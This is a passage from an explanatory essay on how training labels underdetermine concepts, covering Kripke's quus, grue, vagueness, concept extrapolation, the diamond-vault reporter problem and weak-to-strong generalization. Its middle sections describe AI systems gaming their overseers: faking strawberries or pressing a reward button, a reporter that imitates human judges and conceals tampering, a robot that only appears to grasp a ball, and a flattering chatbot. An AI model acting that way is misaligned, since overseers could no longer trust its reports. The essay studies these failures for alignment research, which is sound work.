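Believers in miasma had applied the word to many outbreaks without ever having to choose whether it meant foul air or whatever made people ill. Any finite set of labels leaves some choices of this kind open. Suppose annotators have sorted 1,000 photographs of moles into malignant and benign, and ten more photographs arrive. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways to label the ten, all consistent with the existing labels. Most would be absurd, such as calling a mole malignant because its photograph arrived on a Tuesday, but ruling them out requires something other than the 1,000 labels.

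### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke pressed the point about arithmetic, where answers seem least open to doubt. *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke's commentary on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules, imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. When somebody asks for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "plus" to mean a different function, "quus":

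x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All the person's past sums fit both functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants the person complete knowledge of their own mind and behaviour, then asks which fact shows that they meant plus. Kripke calls the suggestion that they meant the other function "absolutely wild" but not logically impossible, so some fact ought to rule it out.

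The person may remember learning a rule for addition, which was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic can reply that "count" had an odd meaning too, on which the total is 5 whenever either heap had 57 or more marbles. Annotation guidelines have a milder form of the same problem. A guideline might define a rude message as one that shows disregard for the reader, but annotators then have to apply "disregard", and they have applied that word to only a limited number of cases.

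Kripke considers other candidates, including the simplicity of addition, a mental image and a special feeling of meaning plus, and argues on the sceptic's behalf that none of them works. The sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word, which Kripke finds intolerable. The problem about labels doesn't depend on that conclusion, only on the fact that a list of past answers does not determine the next one.

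### What counts as a mistake?

A natural reply is that people are disposed to give answers they have not yet given. Someone who had never added 68 and 57 would still have said 125 if asked, and perhaps that disposition makes "plus" mean addition. Annotators are likewise disposed to label photographs they have never seen. If those dispositions fixed the concept, a model could extend the labels correctly just by predicting what the annotators would have said.

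One objection is that human dispositions don't cover every case. A person would die before finishing reading some very long numbers, and so isn't disposed to add them. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answers that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. Annotators rarely face a message that long, so this dispute matters less for labels than the problem of error.

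The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman named Smith who regularly answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19, because she doesn't carry the one. If her dispositions fix what she means by "plus", then she means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and she has made no mistake. To say that she is wrong, one has to set aside her disposition to forget to carry. But the reason for setting it aside is that it leads her away from addition, which assumes that she means addition, and her dispositions were supposed to settle that.

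Jared Warren (2020) tries to identify the relevant dispositions without assuming what the speaker means. He counts only answers given in normal situations, when the speaker is not drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. The disposition must also be stable, so that the proportion of deviant answers falls towards zero as the speaker answers more questions. According to the encyclopedia, however, a clear-headed speaker might still mean something like quus and reliably make the mistake of giving the sum. Ruling this out seems to require assuming that the speaker means addition.

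The doubt about meaning is serious for disputed labels, though in arithmetic the demand to answer it can look excessive, since nobody seriously thinks the speaker means quus. Suppose alert, well-paid annotators regularly label a blunt regional greeting "rude". They may mean rudeness and be wrong about the greeting, or they may have a concept that covers it and be right. Excluding tired annotators removes slips but doesn't show which description is correct. If the annotators were willing to withdraw the label after learning about the dialect, that would favour the first description, but some may withdraw it while others don't. Choosing between the descriptions requires a standard of error that does not come from the labels, and people argue over labels largely because they lack such a standard.

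### Learning from disagreement

Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to the community. People are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus" when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough. Knowing that someone's answers agree with theirs is useful, for example when they buy five apples from a grocer. But this agreement does not supply a fact that makes Jones's next answer correct, and calling Jones a rule-follower becomes what Pettit calls an "honorific" in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*.

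Pettit wants to keep the idea that people really follow rules. He imagines humanlike creatures who start out following none. They become sensitive to a pattern, as even a simple animal can through conditioning. Because they act together, they become aware of the pattern as something they are all tracking. They also teach one another, and so come to treat a disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is not operating properly.

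For example, when two people sorting tomatoes disagree over whether one is ripe, they usually check the light or cut the tomato open rather than conclude that each has a private concept of ripeness. A practice like this could provide the missing standard of error without anyone first defining "ripe", because an error is whatever such checks would expose. Pettit offers the essay partly as a reply to the philosopher Alexander Miller, who worries that this account might be circular, since creatures who correct one another may already be following rules.

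Even if Pettit's story is not circular, it works best where people can find out what went wrong. The eight pathologists who disagreed over early melanomas were experienced and looked at the same slides. If nobody can point to anything that any of them overlooked, treating disagreement as a sign of error doesn't show who was wrong. Training a model on labels also reproduces only the first stage of the story, the conditioning. A model trained only this way may continue the pattern as people do, but its training gives it no way to treat a disagreement as a reason to check the labels.

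### Grue emeralds and finned mammals

Nelson Goodman had already shown in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that observations raise the same difficulty as sums. In a simplified version of his example, a thing is "grue" if it is green before some future time *t* and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen was green, which fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are grue. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a time, but people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue before *t*, green afterwards) would have to mention a time to define "green".

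Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have long used it to make predictions. This favours the concepts people already have over any that a model might discover. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) looked for a reason to prefer "green" that did not depend on people's habits. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really are alike. Green things resemble one another more than grue things do, and quus is "worse by a disjunction" than plus. On Lewis's view, when past use fits several properties, a word refers to the most natural of them.

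Critics doubt that one notion of naturalness can cover both colours and mathematical functions. They also point out that people usually know what they mean without comparing the naturalness of rival properties. Even if Lewis is right, naturalness mainly rules out concepts that no developer was worried about, such as "malignant until 2030 and benign afterwards". It does not help doctors choose between plausible criteria for "malignant", because each of those is a fairly natural property.

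A related view doesn't require a single ranking of properties. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, Zack Davis considers ancient sailors who counted dolphins as fish. Davis argues that a category is wrong unless it captures some statistical structure in the world, so that knowing a thing belongs to the category helps to predict its other features. The sailors' category does this, because an animal in it probably has fins and a streamlined body. It predicts reproduction less well, since 97% of known fish species lay eggs and dolphins do not.

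Davis also gives a numerical example in which two-thirds of jobs are low in pay and title, and the rest are high in both. A job's title then provides 0.918 bits of information about its pay, enough to determine whether the pay is low or high. If companies give half of the low-paid workers a grand title, the figure falls to about 0.25 bits. The category "vice president" becomes much less useful to a job-seeker, even though nobody has stated a falsehood about pay.

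This can justify preferring a model's judgment to a label. If moles that doctors call benign but the model classifies as malignant later spread as often as other cancers, the model's boundary is better for predicting what doctors care about. But there can be more than one structure, as Davis accepts. Dolphins group with fish by body shape and with mammals by ancestry, and a person's purposes determine which comparison matters. Davis also concedes that when cases are spread evenly, with no gap between clusters, people will be unsure how to classify some of them.

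### Patterns that people cannot see

Models find structure that people miss. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied a known weakness of image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier call a photograph of a dog a cat. They suspected that such changes altered real but fragile patterns, which the classifier had learned because they help to identify cats in ordinary photographs. Many researchers had instead regarded these failures as accidents of training.

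To test this, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a new class for each training photograph, changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the photograph to that class, and gave it the new label. A person would still see, for example, a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". They then trained a new model on these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with their original labels.

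| Training photographs | Accuracy on normal test photographs |
| --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The lowest figure is perhaps the most striking. In that version, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a model that learned from visible shapes would call normal dogs cats. The model must have learned mostly from the invisible patterns. The random version is a little less clear because the changes may have left slight visible traces of the new class, though a separate analysis found that these traces accounted for only a small amount of accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that models can learn such patterns even when visible features indicate a different class, but also argues that some images fool classifiers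 without using the patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier" than any other equally predictive feature. Lewis could answer that naturalness doesn't depend on what is easy for classifiers to learn. If so, ordinary training doesn't ensure that a model will learn the natural property. The same labels fit a concept based on ears and one based on faint pixel patterns, but the two concepts imply different labels for the altered photographs.

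In those cases the model is wrong, because there was a dog in front of the camera. The pixel patterns were good evidence of cats without being part of what makes something a cat. But if a faint texture in photographs of moles reliably accompanied tumours that spread, a model that relied on it could be right when every annotator was wrong. The fact that people can't see a feature therefore doesn't show whether a model is right to use it.

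### A two-millimetre scratch

Sometimes the answer seems open even when the evidence is complete. The annotators in Andrew Ng's example were inconsistent about phone scratches between 1 and 3 mm. Suppose a scratch measures exactly 2 mm and a model classifies it as a defect with 99% confidence. Philosophers who study vagueness disagree about what that confidence could be about.

Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that there is a precise length at which a scratch becomes a defect, although nobody can know what it is. People's use of the word fixes the boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to work out, and slightly different use would have put it somewhere else. Someone who guessed the right side of the boundary in a close case could easily have been wrong, so the guess is not knowledge. On this view the model's answer is true or false, but its confidence is unjustified even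 if the answer is true. A better camera would not help, because everyone already knows the length of the scratch. Training a model on more usage than any person could read would not be enough either, because the labels do not show how usage determines the boundary.

Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), deny that there is such a hidden length. They hold that "defect" can be made precise in many acceptable ways, say with any cut-off from 1 to 3 mm. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. A 4 mm scratch is a defect, but it is neither true nor false that a 2 mm scratch is one, so there is no fact for the model's confident answer to match. A probability of 50% would not be quite right either, since it suggests that one of the answers is correct but unknown.

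On this view, the model can still be plainly wrong about borderline cases. If it calls the 2 mm scratch a defect and an otherwise identical 2.1 mm scratch harmless, no cut-off makes both answers right. The range of acceptable cut-offs seems vague too, which is a difficulty for supervaluationism. It would be strange if 1 mm were an acceptable cut-off and 0.99 mm definitely were not.

Friedrich Waismann, in the essay *Verifiability* (1945), described what he called the "open texture" of ordinary concepts. People who have never hesitated over the word "cat" would not know whether to apply it to a creature that looked like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size. No definition can provide for every such surprise. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, which concerns words like "heap" that people already apply inconsistently. In a case like the giant cat, people have to decide whether to extend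 the word, and a model's confident answer takes the place of that decision. The answer may be sensible, but past use of the word doesn't make it correct.

On Williamson's view, Ng's remedy, an agreed threshold of 1.5 mm, replaces the old concept with a new one whose boundary is known and may be in a different place. For a supervaluationist, it selects one of the acceptable cut-offs. If "defect" has open texture at that point, the annotators have decided a question that the concept left open. On all three accounts, a model's training labels don't justify confidence about the 2 mm scratch. The accounts differ on whether an annotator who disagrees with the model could be mistaken.

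### When features come apart

The surprises Waismann described happen in medicine. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons for repeatedly causing death. They call this "model splintering", where features that used to occur together no longer do, so the old definition fails. They propose concept extrapolation, which extends the concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

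People often disagree about how much meaning a proposal preserves. Most doctors switched to brain death as the criterion for death, presumably because they cared more about a person's chance of waking up than about the heartbeat. Old death certificates would not have given them a reason to switch. Franklin and colleagues also say that only concepts with a mathematical formulation are safe from splintering, but Kripke's sceptic would not accept that even these are safe.

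Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, applies the idea to an AI's goals in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He suggests that when an AI becomes more capable, its model of the world changes, presumably for the better. In his view, the result will go "hideously wrong" if the AI's goals keep their original, naive definitions, so the goals have to change along with the model. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) later tested concept extrapolation on a small scale, using a simple video game in which a program earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" fitted the rewards equally well.

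The researchers then moved the coin to random places in 50,000 new levels. A program with ordinary training reached it in 59.13% of them, but a program that just kept moving or jumping to the right reached it in 55.50%, so the trained program was mostly finding the coin by accident. The researchers' method compared the training levels with 50 new ones without rewards and produced two hypotheses about the goal. A person looked at a picture illustrating each and chose the coin. After further training on that hypothesis, the program reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. A cautious version that pursued both goals without asking anyone reached it in 65.42%.

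The method is proprietary, so it is hard for others to check. A simpler remedy may also be enough for this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when training coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the program learned to find coins wherever they were. But to use that remedy, somebody must first notice that the coin and its position always went together in training. Nobody labeling cases of "death" in 1900 could have added examples of patients whose surgeons would restart their hearts.

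### Training classifiers to disagree

The game had two obvious candidate goals. In most labelled datasets nobody has listed the candidates, and some researchers have tried to make models find them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and both would match every label. Their answers on a photograph of a cow in the desert would show which classifier used the animal and which used the background.

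Their method, DivDis, trains two or more classifiers at once. Each must match the labels, but on a separate set of unlabelled photographs their answers should be statistically independent, so that knowing one classifier's answer does not help to predict the other's. For two classifiers, training minimises roughly

(errors on labelled examples) + λ × I(f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>),

where I is the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled photographs, which is zero when the answers are independent, and λ sets how much independence counts. Simply asking for opposite answers would not do, because a classifier and its exact opposite rely on the same feature. A person then labels a few photographs on which the classifiers differ most, and the developer keeps the classifier that does better.

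Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, using training pictures that showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of classifiers. Choosing the better of two ordinary classifiers gave only 36.0%, so the gain came from making the two classifiers differ. The ordinary classifiers had probably both relied on the background.

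Later work found DivDis more fragile than this suggests. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared it with D-BAT, a similar method that pushes classifiers to disagree on every unlabelled example. D-BAT works best if all the unlabelled cows are on sand and all the camels on grass, because an animal classifier and a background classifier then always disagree. If half the animals are on their usual background, the two classifiers should agree half the time, which suits DivDis. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best conditions. Using the second-best model design instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two classifiers didn't meaningfully improve results.

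One would expect these results if the labels fit a vast number of concepts. Training models to disagree picks out a few of those concepts, and the intended one is among them only if the unlabelled examples and the model's design happen to favour it. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that, with several of the objectives researchers use to make models disagree, even perfect training need not produce the greatest possible disagreement.

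*REALITrees* (2026) takes a more thorough approach for decision trees, which classify by a series of simple tests. It lists every tree that fits the labelled data nearly as well as the best one, then uses the trees' disagreements to choose which cases people should label next. This list resembles the supervaluationist's set of acceptable boundaries, but it can include trees that fit the labels by relying on grass and sand, so somebody has to decide which trees express an acceptable version of the concept.

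### Three meanings of "generalize well"

Researchers would say that all these methods aim to make models generalize well, but Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, separates three meanings of that phrase. A model may correctly predict more human answers of the kind it was trained on, which a test on held-out labels can measure. It may extend a limited training set to the wider world. Steiner's example is a model that has learned to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary and is then given 33, which needs six binary digits when no number in training needed more than five. Finally, a model may give better answers than the flawed examples it learned from, like a program that watches people play Atari games and ends up playing better than they do.

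Progress at predicting similar answers helps with the other two tasks, but Steiner argues that it is not enough. The wider world contains choices that the training data do not settle, so a model has to get the missing information elsewhere. *Deep Value Benchmark* describes an experiment that deliberately created such a gap. Researchers showed language models a person's preferences in which a moral value always appeared with a superficial feature, as if every kind answer were also formal. They then separated the two and checked which one the models followed. Nine widely used models followed the value less often than chance, and larger models were not reliably better. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value helped, but not enough to bring them up to chance.

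Most people would agree with the researchers that the value was the better thing to learn. But the examples fitted both the value and the superficial feature, so a model that followed the feature contradicted none of them. It was wrong about what people usually care about, which it would have had to learn from another source.

Doing better than the examples is even harder to define. In an Atari game, the score shows who played better. For moral questions, Steiner hopes for answers closer to "what we meant", even where they differ from what people would say, and considers perfect imitation of human answers a failure. This assumes that people meant something definite. Steiner's later essay *Goodhart* questions that assumption because humans are physical systems and may have no fixed preferences to recover. An annotator who has never decided what to think about insults between old friends has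 no hidden answer for a model to find, however well the model generalizes from their other labels.

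## Will a capable model learn the concept or the people who label it?

A label records what an annotator noticed, believed and typed, so a model can predict labels better by learning about the annotators as well as the moles or messages they label. A model that has learned to predict the annotators will disagree with one that has learned the concept only where the annotators are wrong, and in those cases ordinary training rewards agreement with the labels.

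### From the strawberry to the button

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment. Some people want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal, and they teach it what a strawberry is by example. One person places objects on the pedestal in front of the AI's camera. Another watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each press comes at the end of a chain of causes:

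strawberry farm → strawberry → someone carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → the watcher sees it → she judges that it is a strawberry → she presses the button

The trainers care about the strawberry on the pedestal, but the training data record only button presses. Other concepts would sort the examples about as well, such as "things from strawberry farms", "things that make the watcher think of strawberries" and "whatever gets the button pressed".

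Concepts later in the chain should fit the labels at least as well as earlier ones. In Yudkowsky's example, the watcher slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button while a scarf is in view. No fact about strawberries or her judgment explains that label, but a model that predicts button presses can take the banana peel into account. It can also use everything the concept of a strawberry offers, because a strawberry's shape is one of the causes of a press. Yudkowsky concludes that once an AI understands the whole chain, the most accurate predictor of the labels will be whatever makes someone or something press the button.

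This becomes dangerous when the AI starts to produce its own objects. It could make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the watcher, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Asking her to judge more objects wouldn't expose the mistake, because she would press the button for the plastic strawberry too. A supervisor with the power to overrule her would only add another step between the object and the label. The AI might also behave well at first, when strawberries are the best explanation it can find for the labels, and change once it has learned enough psychology.

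Yudkowsky suggests that a learning algorithm might keep its model of the watcher separate from its concept of a strawberry. But knowledge about the watcher can still enter the concept indirectly, because the AI might learn some very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that is shared by everything that would fool the watcher. Yudkowsky still doesn't consider the problem impossible.

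### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues study the same difficulty using the example of an AI that operates the machinery of a building that protects a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the building's camera will show after a sequence of actions. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that the video looks normal. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but people watching the video see only what looks like the diamond.

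The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases that people can judge confidently, and hope that it will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge.

Training might produce a direct translator, which answers by putting the predictor's conclusions into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into, say, "in the thief's bag". Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would say.

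| Is the diamond still there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond plainly in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief plainly takes it | No | No | No |
| Annotator overlooks a theft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perfect fake, after training | None | No | Yes |

The translator and the simulator give identical answers on error-free labels, so these labels provide no reason to prefer either. When an annotator makes a mistake, the label favours the simulator, which reproduces the mistake, over the translator, which contradicts it.

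Better-informed annotators would help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, secretly tamper with it and then supply the label. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws to exploit. The operator uses flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that there was no tampering. A reporter that simulates the observer will contradict the operator's label. But a reporter that simulates a more careful human, who checks all hundred flaws, will match every label and still miss any tampering that no human could have thought of.

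Christiano and colleagues doubt that simplicity will lead training to the direct translator rather than the human simulator. Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The AI tracks every cell. The people see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator needs only the people's rules of thumb about how objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

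People might still catch a simulator by comparing its answers to different questions. Suppose they think the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of hiding the theft by tampering with the camera. The predictor calculates that after a certain harmless-looking operation on the computer's memory, the chance of tampering is 49%. A direct translator will report a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe. A simulator starts from the predicted videos, half of which show the diamond in place. A person who doesn't see what the memory operation does would find the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports 25% for each and almost never reports both together. This pattern would be a warning sign, although Christiano and colleagues describe how a reporter could adjust its answers to hide it.

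These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their examples show that agreement with human labels can't guarantee a direct translator, but they don't show how often real training would produce a simulator.

### What is a predictable mistake worth?

Mistaken labels can strongly favour a model of the annotators. In an invented example, annotators label 1,000 photographs of moles and get 100 wrong. All 100 show malignant moles that lack dark pigment, which the annotators call benign.

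Consider a learner that has the true concept of malignancy and allows for a 10% chance that any label is wrong. Its log loss is the sum, over all the labels, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that the annotators actually chose. For each of the 900 correct labels this is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and for each wrong one it is −ln 0.1, or about 2.303:

900 × 0.105 + 100 × 2.303 ≈ 325 nats ≈ 469 bits.

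(Nats and bits measure the same thing with different logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Another learner has the same concept plus an extra clause, "benign if pale". It predicts every label with certainty, so its log loss is zero, but its rule is longer. A standard way to compare the two learners is to add the bits needed to state each rule to the bits needed to record the labels once the rule is known, and prefer the smaller total. At eight bits per character, the extra clause takes 112 bits, so the total for the learner that copies the annotators' mistakes is 357 bits smaller. Any addition that predicts all 100 mistakes will give a smaller total if it takes less than 469 bits, or about 58 characters of plain text.

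If the 100 wrong labels were instead scattered at random, no short clause would pick them out. The learner could list them, but specifying which 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 464 bits, and specifying that there are 100 takes up to ten more. The list would save no bits and would not help with the next photograph. The best rule would then be the true concept with an allowance for noise.

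Many real sets of labels contain both kinds of mistake. The value of predicting the systematic ones depends on how many there are:

| Labels | Wrong labels | Value of predicting the systematic mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10, all systematic | 81 bits |
| 1,000 | 100, of which 60 systematic | 227 bits |
| 1,000 | 100, all systematic | 469 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,000, all systematic | 4,690 bits |

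The clause "benign if pale" takes 112 bits in every row, so it is worth adding in every row except the top one. Collecting more labels from the same annotators therefore makes their habits easier to learn, along with the concept.

Training a neural network doesn't literally minimise the length of a rule, and what counts as a short rule depends on what the network can already represent. "Pale" takes few bits to specify for a network that has seen many photographs. A full theory of how doctors look at moles would take far more than 469 bits if the network had to build it from nothing. But the network can learn the doctors' habits one at a time, as long as each improves its predictions enough to justify the added complexity. Christiano and colleagues also point out that a realistic predictor would already need a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse.

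Christiano and colleagues see very low error rates as one way to keep the labels from favouring the simulator. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough, because the training set will probably contain no mistakes. Checking every label that carefully would be expensive, so they suggest searching for the few labels that most influence which reporter training produces, and discarding them or relabelling them more carefully. Relabelling would not fix mistakes that every annotator makes.

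### Reasoning about annotators or like them

The argument so far assumes that a model will learn whatever best predicts the labels. In a 2015 essay, Christiano distinguished two kinds of generalization that might produce equally good predictions. One system for labelling videos predicts which label a human would choose. Another matches videos to descriptions in roughly the way a human brain does, without representing a human labeller. Both would label ordinary videos of fruit correctly, but they could differ on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple". The first might label it "apple", since some annotators would take the money, while the second would find some writing and no apple.

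Christiano thought the outcome would depend on how the system learns. Searching for the shortest program that fits the labels tends to produce reasoning about the annotators, presumably because a short program can run long enough to work out how a person would react. Searching for a small circuit, which must answer in a limited number of steps, tends to produce reasoning like the annotators' own. Neural networks have usually been closer to circuits, but models that reason at length before answering are less limited in the number of steps they can take.

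Language models get most of their abilities from predicting large amounts of text, and human ratings then adjust their behaviour. Optimists infer that the models already use human concepts, so the ratings need only bring out good behaviour that is already there. Pessimists reply that the same text describes how people flatter and fool one another, which makes raters' weaknesses easier to learn. In a 2017 experiment, people judged short videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. It had no earlier concept of grasping, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned from a great deal of text what helpful answers look like, and users' ratings still seem to have pushed one version of it towards flattery.

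Even a model that reasons like its annotators can be wrong. A model that recognised strawberries exactly as the watcher does would ignore bribes and banana peels, but a good plastic strawberry would fool it too. To do better than its annotators, a model has to treat some cases differently than they do.

### When a student can't copy its teacher

To study how a model can do better than its labels, researchers have one model, the teacher, label examples for another, the student. If a strong student does better than its weaker teacher, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove that this can happen when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making others.

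Their example is a crude teacher that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by giving weight to only those two words, and it will be no better than its teacher. Another student might represent reviews so that those with similar meanings lie close together. If the teacher mislabels a glowing review because it mentions a "horrible" villain, that review will still lie near many glowing reviews that the teacher labels correctly. To match the teacher's mistake, the student would have to get some of those neighbours wrong, which would increase its training error.

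Their theorem puts a limit on the student's error among examples that truly belong to one class. If the student always gives neighbouring examples the same answer, and certain other conditions hold, then

student's true error ≤ *d* + α(1 − 3*c*/2).

Here *d* is the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and α is the share that the teacher gets wrong. The number *c* measures how closely the correctly labelled examples surround the wrongly labelled ones. Roughly, if *c* is 1, any group that makes up 70% of the correctly labelled examples has at least 70% of the wrongly labelled ones as neighbours.

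Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of examples, the student disagrees with it on 8% (*d* = 0.08), and *c* is 1. The student's true error is then at most 0.08 + 0.10 × (1 − 1.5) = 3%. If the student copied every label, *d* would be zero and the formula would give a maximum error of −5%, which is impossible, so under these assumptions no student that treats neighbours alike can copy the teacher perfectly.

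The theorem doesn't require the teacher's mistakes to be random. A fixed rule like the one for film reviews makes the same mistakes every time, and the student can correct them if they lie among enough correctly labelled neighbours. But the pale melanomas in the earlier example would mostly lie near one another, and the annotators got all of them wrong. With *c* close to zero, the limit on the student's error is *d* + α, which is never lower than the teacher's error rate.

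Lang and colleagues found both outcomes when they trained a student, a simple classifier built on a language model's representations, with labels from the film-review rule. For truly negative reviews, where they estimated *c* at 0.85, the teacher was wrong on 11% and the student on 4% in the worst of its five training runs. For truly positive reviews, where *c* was only about 0.50, the teacher was wrong on 33% and the student on 35% in its worst run. So the student corrected mistakes only in the class where the teacher made fewer of them.

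A related inequality connects the student's improvement to how badly it fits the labels. As *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) presents it,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. The student does better than the teacher whenever misfit exceeds the remainder ε. In an ideal case ε vanishes, but that case involves an averaged version of the teacher that researchers generally can't compute. A large misfit is therefore not enough to show that a student has improved, since it may simply have learned badly.

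### More labels and stronger students

If a student improves on its teacher because it can't copy every mistake, a stronger student or more labels might remove that advantage. Some mathematical results are encouraging. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied simple two-layer networks in which the student is stronger because it is wider. In the best case, the student's error was proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. They also found conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all.

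The kind of error matters too. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. A student can filter out much of the random variation in its teacher's answers. But a teacher that cannot represent part of the truth limits the student's performance, even if the student could have learned the missing part from better labels. Similarly, a student can average out the slips of a hundred tired annotators, but it can't correct the errors they make because none of them has noticed a particular feature of moles.

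Random errors can also become systematic. A teacher model learns partly from accidents in its training data, and because the model is fixed once trained, those accidents become permanent quirks of its answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows how the number of labels affects whether a student inherits such errors. In the paper's simplest setting, the student learns in the same way as the teacher and has no advantage in capacity. Under some conditions, it does better than the teacher only if the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it doesn't learn enough of the truth, and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise.

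They also gave the student more features than the teacher. Whichever was scarcer, labels or features, then determined how much of the teacher's error the student filtered out. A student with plenty of both can therefore lose its advantage. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues had earlier observed the same decline in language models with too many labels.

Longer training can have a similar effect. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed image-processing networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear* and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training but could get worse if training continued too long. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has exactly the same error on the real task as the teacher.

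The AI researcher Abram Demski argues in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) that a strong enough student will eventually learn to mimic its teacher. Demski compares a student that can't do this to someone reading a textbook full of typos. If the reader considers only grammatical sentences, they can't predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. A reader who could also model the typist would learn to predict the typos.

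A student might need to be far stronger than its teacher to copy every quirk. Similarly, as Demski points out, a computer has to be much more powerful than an old games console to reproduce the console's behaviour faithfully. Imitation could be easier if the student's earlier training data included text that the teacher wrote.

Demski also questions how much weak-to-strong generalization can achieve if the usual explanation for it is right. The explanation is that a strong model has already learned good behaviour from human text, and the teacher's labels merely bring it out. At most, the labels could then produce roughly the best behaviour in that text. This limit matters for concepts like "rude" and "helpful", because a computer can't check whether they have been applied correctly. It would not limit AI ability in general, since models can also learn from tasks with checkable answers.

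### Giving the labels less weight

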